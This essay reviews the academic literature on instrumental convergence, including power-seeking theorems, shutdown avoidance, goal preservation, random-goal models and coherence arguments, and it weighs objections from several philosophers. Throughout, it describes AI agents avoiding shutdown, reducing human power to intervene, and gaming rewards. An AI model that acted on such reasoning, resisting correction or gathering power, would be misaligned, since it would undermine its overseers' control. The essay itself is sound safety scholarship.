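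Suppose an agent reaches a fork. If it goes left, it enters room L and can never leave. If it goes right, it enters room R1, where it can stay or move on to room R2 and stay there. Swapping the labels of L and R1 turns "stay in L forever" into "stay in R1 forever", which is one of the agent's options on the right. The right side therefore contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do on the left, plus one more option.

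Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much power for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if you take any distribution of rewards and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, the state with more options has greater power in at least as many cases as it has less. In the proof, whenever L has more power than R1, swapping their rewards gives R1 more power than L. This pairs each case favoring L with a different case favoring R1, so the cases favoring L can't outnumber those favoring R1.

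A companion theorem applies the same reasoning to actions. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the first part contains a relabelled copy of the second, the first action is optimal in at least as many cases as the second. Thorstad (2026) sums this up in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by saying that preserving options tends to be optimal. Both theorems hold at every discount factor, but "at least as many" allows for a tie.

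Suppose the rewards at the fork are 5, 2 and 0. There are six ways to assign them to L, R1 and R2. When γ is below 0.4, going left is optimal in three cases and going right in the other three. When γ is above 0.4, going right is optimal in four. The case that changes has 2 in L, 0 in R1 and 5 in R2. By going right, the agent gives up a reward of 2 at the next step to get 5 at every step after that, which is worthwhile when 5γ > 2. In this example, the agent tends to choose the side with more options only when it is patient enough to postpone payoff.

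### A choice between shutdown and a hub

Often an agent needs an extra step to reach a wider choice. Suppose one action leads to permanent shutdown and another leads to a hub. From the hub the agent can go to any of three end states, and it stays in the one it chooses. The rewards of all these states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Let D be the reward for being shut down, H the reward for the hub, and M the highest reward among the three end states. The agent spends one step in the hub and all later steps in the best end state, so going to the hub is better when

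(1 − γ)H + γM > D.

With γ near 1, the hub's own reward hardly matters, and the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the highest reward among the three end states. Each of these four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to the hub is best for 3/4 of reward functions. With γ near 0, the agent compares only the rewards for the hub and shutdown, and the hub is best for 1/2. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is exactly 1/2 + γ/4, which is 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9.

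The increase from 1/2 to 3/4 comes from postponement. For 30 per cent of reward functions, the hub gives less reward than shutdown but leads to an end state that gives more, so a patient agent goes to the hub and an impatient one shuts down. For 5 per cent, the hub gives more reward than shutdown but all three end states give less, so the patient agent shuts down and the impatient one goes to the hub. For the remaining 65 per cent, both agents make the same choice.

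The two relabelling theorems don't cover this example. If shutdown and an end state swap labels, the copy is inexact, because the agent enters shutdown directly but passes through the hub on its way to an end state. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends on where the agent ends up, and the agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of permanent destinations. Here, the three end states form the larger set, because they contain a relabelled copy of shutdown and two other states.

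Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents generally avoid shutdown, because an agent that shuts down can't reach any other final situation. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the game keeps its rules but an arbitrary reward function replaces its score, avoiding immediate death is usually still best, since a living player can reach thousands of final situations.

An agent that maximises its average reward will accept any finite delay, because a finite number of bad steps has no effect on an average over infinitely many. If the workshop never closed, five days of lost production would not change the program's average. The theorem thus applies exactly only where postponing reward does not lower the agent's score. Turner and colleagues show that if an action strictly increases an agent's power in this limiting case, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the connection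 between optimal behaviour at γ near 1 and optimal behaviour in the limit to later work.

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about options and shutdown. They conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few goals with very high values can raise it even if most goals gain nothing. Thorstad doubts that counting reassigned rewards reveals much about how an actual agent will behave, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow denies that power is among the convergent subgoals.

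### From optimal policies to trained agents

Training rarely produces an optimal policy in a complicated environment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its target, for instance by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can redirect its choices. They find power-seeking tendencies in many retargetable procedures, including some that learn from experience, and use this result to reason about what an agent might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

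Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add the effect of training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, represented as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training is optimal for that goal. Many reward functions may satisfy this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end explained the agent's behaviour equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

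Krakovna and Kramar analyse an agent that faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect during training, so swapping those rewards among the states produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can revisit some other states, so shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states makes continuing optimal. When n states allow such a swap, each goal that makes shutdown optimal has n counterparts that make continuing optimal. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that make one or the other optimal therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 75 per cent if n is 3 and 99 per cent if n is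 99.

The number n depends on how patient the agent is. A state counts towards n if the agent's expected discounted visits to it total more than one. Suppose the agent reaches a state on its tenth step and then stays there. The discounted visits total about 0.67 at γ = 0.8, which is too few for the state to count, and about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, which is enough. A longer planning horizon therefore adds more distant states to the count and raises the share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown.

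This share is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplifying assumption that they would like later work to relax. They say the same of the assumptions that no reward is negative and that the agent can't return to any training state. If rewards could be negative, an agent might shut down to avoid something worse. If training had taught the agent something general about shutdown, the rewards of the new states would no longer be interchangeable.

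### Random goals and decision trees

Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, assume a universe made up of separate regions, and the work that follows Turner assumes that rewards add up over time. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent follows branches, some that it chooses and some that chance determines, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way.

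To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines an agent with a random utility function. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, so that any reassignment of the same utilities is equally likely. It must not rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and it must almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which ranks above the other in power:

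- Convergence is weak if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- It is absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

In each case the result must hold for every random process that meets the conditions.

For Tarsney, an agent's power depends on which lotteries it can bring about from its position. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of A or B. He considers four ways one position could give an agent more power than another.

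| Definition | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X (strict) |
| Interiority | whichever lottery Y offers, X also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | chooses X with probability 1 (absolute) |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X (weak) |
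| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose X (strict) |

As an example of inclusion, suppose Y offers a choice between outcomes A and B, while X offers A, B or C. An agent whose favourite is C chooses X. Any other agent can get its favourite in either position, so it tosses a coin. If no two outcomes have the same utility, the random agent chooses X with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Only an agent whose favourite is C would give up anything to reach X. With interiority, every agent with any preferences can do better in X, so each will give up something or take some risk to get there, as long as the sacrifice or risk is small enough. Tarsney doesn't estimate how much a typical agent would give up.

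Relabelling allows more comparisons but weakens the result. Suppose Y offers one lottery, which gives outcome A a chance of 1/2, B a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 1/6. X offers two lotteries. One gives chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If A and B swap labels, the lottery in Y becomes one of the lotteries in X, so X gives more power under permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B chooses Y, and an agent that prefers B to A chooses X. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to choose X or Y, even though X has an extra option.

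Tarsney connects these definitions to the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom discuss. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and an agent that survives could obtain roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival increases power by inclusion. Free information never reduces the available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. He considers the case for resources more tenuous, because money or computing power increases power by interiority only if it helps with every possible end, which is an idealisation. He also notes that real options rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices rule something out.

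Tarsney's trees put choices in order but have no discount factor. Delay matters only if the agent ranks a late outcome below an early one, and a random utility function is just as likely to rank it higher. Every path through a finite tree also ends in an outcome, so the agent can't postpone its payoff forever. The results therefore support gaining options before using them when the agent gives up little to do so, but they don't predict how long it would keep gaining them.

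### Options that power can't rank

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair can be even weakly convergent, unless one knows more about how the agent gets its utility function.

His proof uses a choice between two positions that give an agent different kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a chance of 1/9. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, prefers to rule out the bad one, because that gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers to raise the chance of the good one,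 because that gives 1/4 rather than 1/9. Neither position is therefore more powerful for both agents.

By contrast, Turner and colleagues' formula ranks all states by giving each one a number. It can do this because it uses a particular distribution of reward functions, and a different distribution can change the order. To predict an AI system's behavior from such a ranking, one would need to know something about the goals its training tends to produce.

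The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than this, because absolute power lets it choose its favourite outcome, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

Whether an agent should try to gain absolute power depends on what it could get without trying. Suppose success would bring its best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure would have a utility of 0. If the agent could get 0.5 without trying, it should try only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it could get 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power than for agents in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky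 and means giving up other things they may value.

One agent's power does not always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from the rest. He expects more conflict when agents want different things and none will give way, but he leaves the conditions for such conflict to later work. He does not claim that the goals of future AI systems will resemble random draws, and he allows that their values might predictably make them uninterested in power.

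## The objection that usefulness does not imply pursuit

The theorems about power describe what would be optimal for most goals an agent could have. Several philosophers accept much of this mathematics but doubt that it predicts what AI systems will do. They argue that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. The prediction that agents will postpone payoffs relies on the same inference, because an agent that builds capacity first must prefer doing so to taking an earlier payoff.

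### Money and bank robbery

Thorstad, developing an argument from his 2024 working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, names the two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would be likely to pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

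He illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to most people.

Thorstad criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the goals people intend will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, until humanity is completely disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support the steps about alignment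 and power-seeking. Thorstad replies that even Goal Pursuit would not be enough, because it does not specify how much power the agents would seek.

The bank example works because Thorstad has other final goals that count against robbery, whereas a program whose only goal is to make paperclips has none. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, the program leaves the neighbour's wire alone only if it gives enough weight to the neighbour's yard. Thorstad's example therefore doesn't refute convergence for a single-minded agent, but it shows that a prediction of catastrophe needs a premise about what else the agent values. The example doesn't affect Goal Realization or a modest form of Goal Pursuit. With 30 days to run, the workshop program builds its second machine, but that doesn't establish whether it will take the neighbour's wire.

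In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) makes a similar point about effort. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Some reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small already assumes something about the agent's desires.

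His answer is right about drawbacks such as harm to other people, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. It is less convincing about time, because a more capable agent with the same goal can gain the same capacity while sacrificing less progress toward it. If the program could build its second machine in one day instead of five, the workshop would have to stay open for only more than two days, instead of more than ten, to make building it worthwhile.

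### What the theorems leave open

One of Thorstad's three charges against the theorems of Turner and colleagues is what he calls premise shifting. The theorems show that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, whereas Carlsmith's argument depends on agents wanting enough power to disempower people. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument, as a reply to the claim that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over, since it doesn't show that a system would try.

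Thorstad considers two arguments for Turner and colleagues' conjecture about patient agents gathering resources at the expense of others. The first is that an agent might need resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But Gallow points out that disempowering people could also close options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second argument relies on defining power as average success across goals. But under that definition, an agent seeks power whenever it tries to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

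The result about shutdown remains, and it matters to anyone who expects to be able to switch off a faulty system, even if the system does not pursue power over people.

On threat durability, Thorstad argues that a simple change to the environment would remove the danger. In the earlier example with a hub and three end states, a very patient agent avoids shutdown for 3/4 of reward functions. Suppose the designers replace the one shutdown state with 97 states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can move among these states or stay in any one, but it can never leave the group. If the rewards are again independent draws from one distribution, the best of the 100 possible resting places has a 97 per cent chance of being in Dreamland, so nearly every very patient agent goes there. The designers can make each Dreamland state a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

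Thorstad considers two responses. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat would be easy to fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If 97 states can count as one, we can learn little about how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown by counting the states it could reach by doing so.

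Dreamland does not affect Omohundro's informal argument, which does not rely on counting states. A program whose goal is to obtain paperclips gets none by shutting down or by counting sheep, no matter how many ways there are to count them, so it has a reason to avoid both.

The third charge is that permuted goals do not motivate the agent. The theorems count how many reassignments of an agent's rewards favour a choice, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those numbers swapped would rob her, but this has no influence on what Thorstad does. The count would matter only if he could easily have ended up with the swapped values, which he denies.

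Thorstad then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, 18 put a crime first, up from half when there were only two acts. Yet the longer list does not make Thorstad any more likely to become a criminal. He argues that the same holds for an intelligent agent that can learn values and has had reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, training. In his 2024 paper, he makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". A theorem that assumes nothing about the people who build a system shows at most that they need to use some judgement.

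This is the most serious of the three charges, because it applies to every argument that counts goals without saying how agents come to have them. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by counting only goals that fit the agent's training, though they assume that training is equally likely to produce each of these. The strength of the charge depends on what the training covered. A child receives constant feedback about helping and robbing people, so is very unlikely to grow up with those values swapped. The CoinRun agent received no feedback that distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. The counting argument therefore keeps some force where training did not distinguish between outcomes.

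### How misaligned an agent would have to be

One reply to Thorstad is that catastrophe requires only agents with bad goals, and people will probably build some. The argument from misalignment, as he calls it, is that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, which would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but poses little threat.

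He suggests two stronger kinds of misalignment that could support the argument. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it gives that harm some weight, but it can achieve so much of another goal that the gain outweighs the harm. For example, an agent that regards human disempowerment as equivalent to losing a billion paperclips would still accept it in order to make two billion more.

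People who expect severe misalignment often point to rewards that fail to capture what designers want. Russell imagines a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive to speed up its trials. In an experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal in training, as the CoinRun agent did. Another agent that learned to open chests with keys began to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such goals may be hard to detect, especially if the agent has a reason to hide them.

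Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the required degree of misalignment. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested giving everyone tumours, it refused for the right moral reasons. He expects systems to misgeneralise less as they become more capable and train on a broader range of situations.

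GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it can recognise an unacceptable plan, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task with tools and a target to meet. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks those who predict catastrophe to argue that superintelligent agents will be badly deficient in one or the other. Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem", in which theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, an agent could fully understand those reasons and not care about them.

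Thorstad therefore shows that his opponents have more to prove, but not that severe misalignment is unlikely. An agent with badly wrong goals and enough ability would still have reason to take power. How often training produces such agents is an empirical question.

### Choosing with random desires

Gallow examines the thesis by asking what a rational agent would probably choose if its desires were random. He describes desires by assigning a number to each possible world, a complete way things could turn out. The random draw must meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected number. Each world's number is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

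He doubts that training would produce desires in this way, but he grants it for the sake of argument, because it fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The worlds include the agent's own actions. An agent that likes calculating the digits of pi may therefore dislike stopping to turn people into computers, even if the computers would be useful.

Gallow proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. He also proves that each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

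He does find three biases. One is that the agent tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options have certain results and a third is a coin toss between two other results, with the value of each result drawn from the same normal distribution. Each certain option is best about 35 per cent of the time, and the coin toss about 30 per cent. The expected utility of the toss is an average of two values, which is less often extreme than a single value, so the toss is less likely to be either the best or the worst of the three.

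The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will choose between a and b tomorrow. If it changes its desires today, it will certainly choose a. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever it likes more. It therefore compares one world, where it has changed and gets a, with the better of two worlds where it has not changed. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

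Finally, the agent tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The agent gives up an immediate payoff for a later one, but it isn't investing, because waiting doesn't improve the later prizes. It is also as likely to enjoy a delay as to mind it.

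Gallow leaves survival and resources off his list because none of the three biases reliably favours them. An agent that enhances its own intelligence can't foresee what it will choose afterwards, so enhancement may leave more to chance, as may keeping a highly disruptive agent alive. To show that a bias towards later choices is not a bias towards survival, he imagines an agent choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play.

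The roulette example separates survival from further choices by making the safe option end the game. In ordinary life, though, an agent usually stops having choices only when it dies. Gallow accepts that survival and further choices may go together in particular decisions, so his example shows only that they don't always do so, and the link could still be common.

Gallow also warns that a bias toward an action doesn't make that action likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. An agent could likewise be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. His analysis still supports a tendency to preserve goals and keep options open in many decisions,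 but not all.

### An action that prepares for later ones

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, objected that his models contain no action like those on Bostrom's list. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue a goal later, and a one-off decision has no later steps. The commenter proposed an environment that runs for a million steps and whose state is a list of 1,000 numbers. An ordinary action changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends a step improving its technology, its later actions can change a number by 0.1. The commenter expected most agents with random goals to improve their technology early and use it afterwards.

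Gallow replied that he had tried to prove results about every decision, not about one particular environment. An agent that chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is as likely to prefer a plan for gaining power as any other plan. He added that two of the biases he had described conflict here, because improving technology may open up more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

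The commenter answered that the question is how likely an agent's best plan is to begin with a given action, not which of two complete plans the agent prefers. A random agent may be as likely to prefer a million small changes as to prefer one improvement followed by 999,999 particular large changes. But many plans begin with the improvement, and for nearly every agent the best plan could be one of them. The commenter also suggested keeping the number of available actions the same after the improvement and removing all uncertainty, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply.

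A smaller version shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an agent has ten steps to move a number from 0 as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. At each step it can raise the number by 0.01, lower it by 0.01 or leave it alone. It can also use the first step to make an improvement, after which each change is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Without the improvement, the agent can move the number by at most 0.1 in either direction. With it, the agent can move the number by up to 0.9, but only in steps of 0.1. Improving first gets the number closer to the target than never improving for 85 per cent of targets. For most targets within 0.1 of 0, the larger steps leave the number further from the target.

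Suppose instead that the agent has Gallow's random desires, which assign an independent value to every complete sequence of events. Larger changes no longer help, because a sequence of large changes is no more likely to have a high value than a sequence of small ones. If the agent has four possible first actions, each followed by the same number of sequences, the best sequence has only a 1/4 chance of beginning with the improvement.

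The reply to Gallow therefore succeeds only if the agent values similar outcomes similarly, which his third condition rules out. Other commenters objected to that condition, and one thought it "very strongly violated in practice". In the workshop, it would make the program as likely to prefer a month with 3,000 clips to one with 5,000 as the reverse, and few people would describe such a program as wanting paperclips. Extra capacity usually helps when more of something, or a closer match, is better. Gallow shows that rational choice alone gives no general tendency to build capacity, but a fairly modest assumption about the form of the goal restores the case for postponement if the agent has enough time to use what it builds.

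Clark (2026) gives another response in *The Veto Variable*, one that doesn't rely on random goals. Clark argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is switched off too soon will achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. Human power to intervene is therefore a disadvantage to an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction, unless the goal itself depends on the people who hold that power. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The agent would leave human control in place if every way of reducing it did more harm than good to the agent's goal.

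### What it means to promote a goal

Thorstad and Gallow mostly question whether agents will pursue what is useful to them, while Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the claim of usefulness itself. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. A person who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument also needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that nobody can assess this premise without an account of what promotion is.

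He points out that philosophers have often looked for things that help with almost any goal, usually reaching more hopeful conclusions than Bostrom, who uses the same form of argument to reach a frightening one. John Rawls held that people would want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life, and used this to argue for principles of justice. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another.

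On a natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some alternative would, so whether it does can depend on which alternative is chosen. Suppose the workshop is open for eight days and the goal is to make at least 500 clips. If the program builds a second machine, it makes 600 clips and succeeds. Building promotes the goal compared with leaving everything switched off, but not compared with running the one machine, which would make 800 clips and also succeed.

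Sharadin considers probabilistic accounts of promotion and accounts based on fit with the goal. He argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's conclusion and that accepting either one undermines it. This challenges claims that resources promote goals in general, but it is a much weaker objection to a calculation that compares specific plans. The workshop program can still calculate the expected number of clips from each plan and choose the plan with the most, without any theory of promotion. Even if Bostrom's premise were true, it would give the agent only a reason to acquire resources, and other reasons could outweigh it.

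### An agent that seeks its own death

The value of survival can depend on how designers write down the rewards, even though survival seems the most certain item on Bostrom's list. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. For such an agent, death is worth exactly as much as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

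They prove that the agent avoids certain, immediate death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if rewards lie between −1 and 0. The proof leaves out cases in which every available action has a value of 0. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Staying alive is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so it stays alive. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −4 while death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself if it can.

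Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged because it affects all plans equally, but here it changes the behaviour because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. The designers could restore the original behaviour by giving the agent a reward of −1 for each step it is dead, which would make death worth −10.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the result as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. They also caution that their agents are incomputable and that real ones may behave differently.

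The result is consistent with Bostrom's condition that survival is useful to an agent that can do more for its goal by continuing to exist. It refutes only the stronger idea that every reward maximiser will try to survive. It also concerns agents whose goal is their own reward. If a workshop program's goal is instead to make paperclips, those it has made remain after it is shut down, so shutdown doesn't reset its achievement to zero. Even an agent that aims to end its own existence may first need to acquire resources and new abilities if it lacks the means to do so.

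Martin and colleagues also describe an agent that values survival but may come to underestimate the danger. AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment, does not know in advance how risky its surroundings are. As long as it survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, even if the true risk remains. Only its own death could show it that its surroundings are dangerous, and it can't learn from that. It may therefore do too little to protect itself, even though survival is useful to it.

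## The objection that AI systems need not be patient maximisers

Even if a patient maximiser would gather resources first, AI developers may not be building patient maximisers. The workshop program has one goal, ranks every outcome by it, and counts every clip in full until the workshop closes. A real system might have no settled ranking, look only a short way ahead, or have a goal it can finish. It might also take instructions in ordinary words and understand them as a person would. Some of these possibilities weaken the case for postponement much more than others.

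### Coherence arguments

Omohundro's agent that keeps paying to travel between Memphis, New York and Chicago is the victim of a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. Coherence arguments generalise from such examples. According to these arguments, any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to sure losses, and sufficiently advanced AI systems will not leave themselves exposed in this way. If so, advanced systems would behave as maximisers whatever their design.

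The arguments draw on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that may yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
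- Continuity: if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not show that violating its conditions leads to losses, so a coherence argument also needs, for each condition, a money pump against agents that violate it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for the first three conditions but not for continuity.

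Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the money pump for completeness fails. In this pump, an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to one side doesn't make it prefer that side. If the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, it may trade both for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. It may then trade the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg either. It has lost a dollar for nothing, although it knew about both offers in advance.

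But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the rule forbids the egg alone, and the only alternative is even worse. Then every available option is worse than the egg and the dollar, and an agent that foresaw this would not have given them up. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

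According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since developed this reply into a formal choice rule. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, so they do not work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. A commenter on Thornley's post thought its title went too far, since one can prove narrower theorems about agents that put a price on every swap. The commenter still agreed that coherence alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because one also has to argue that the system will have goals. The commenter considered that plausible on other grounds.

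Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. He rejects the coherence argument for other reasons, one of which is that there is no money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a terrible outcome, however tiny. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though the payment may look foolish.

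Bales also doubts that competition would remove every such weakness. A flaw in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if someone knows about the flaw and is willing and able to exploit it, and a swindler could lie to the agent instead. Removing the flaws takes effort that developers could use for other improvements. Many successful companies have boards that decide by majority vote, even though this can produce circular preferences like the traveller's.

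His last objection bears most directly on postponement. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so to predict whether a system will build a second machine, we need to know something about its utility function, not just that it maximises one.

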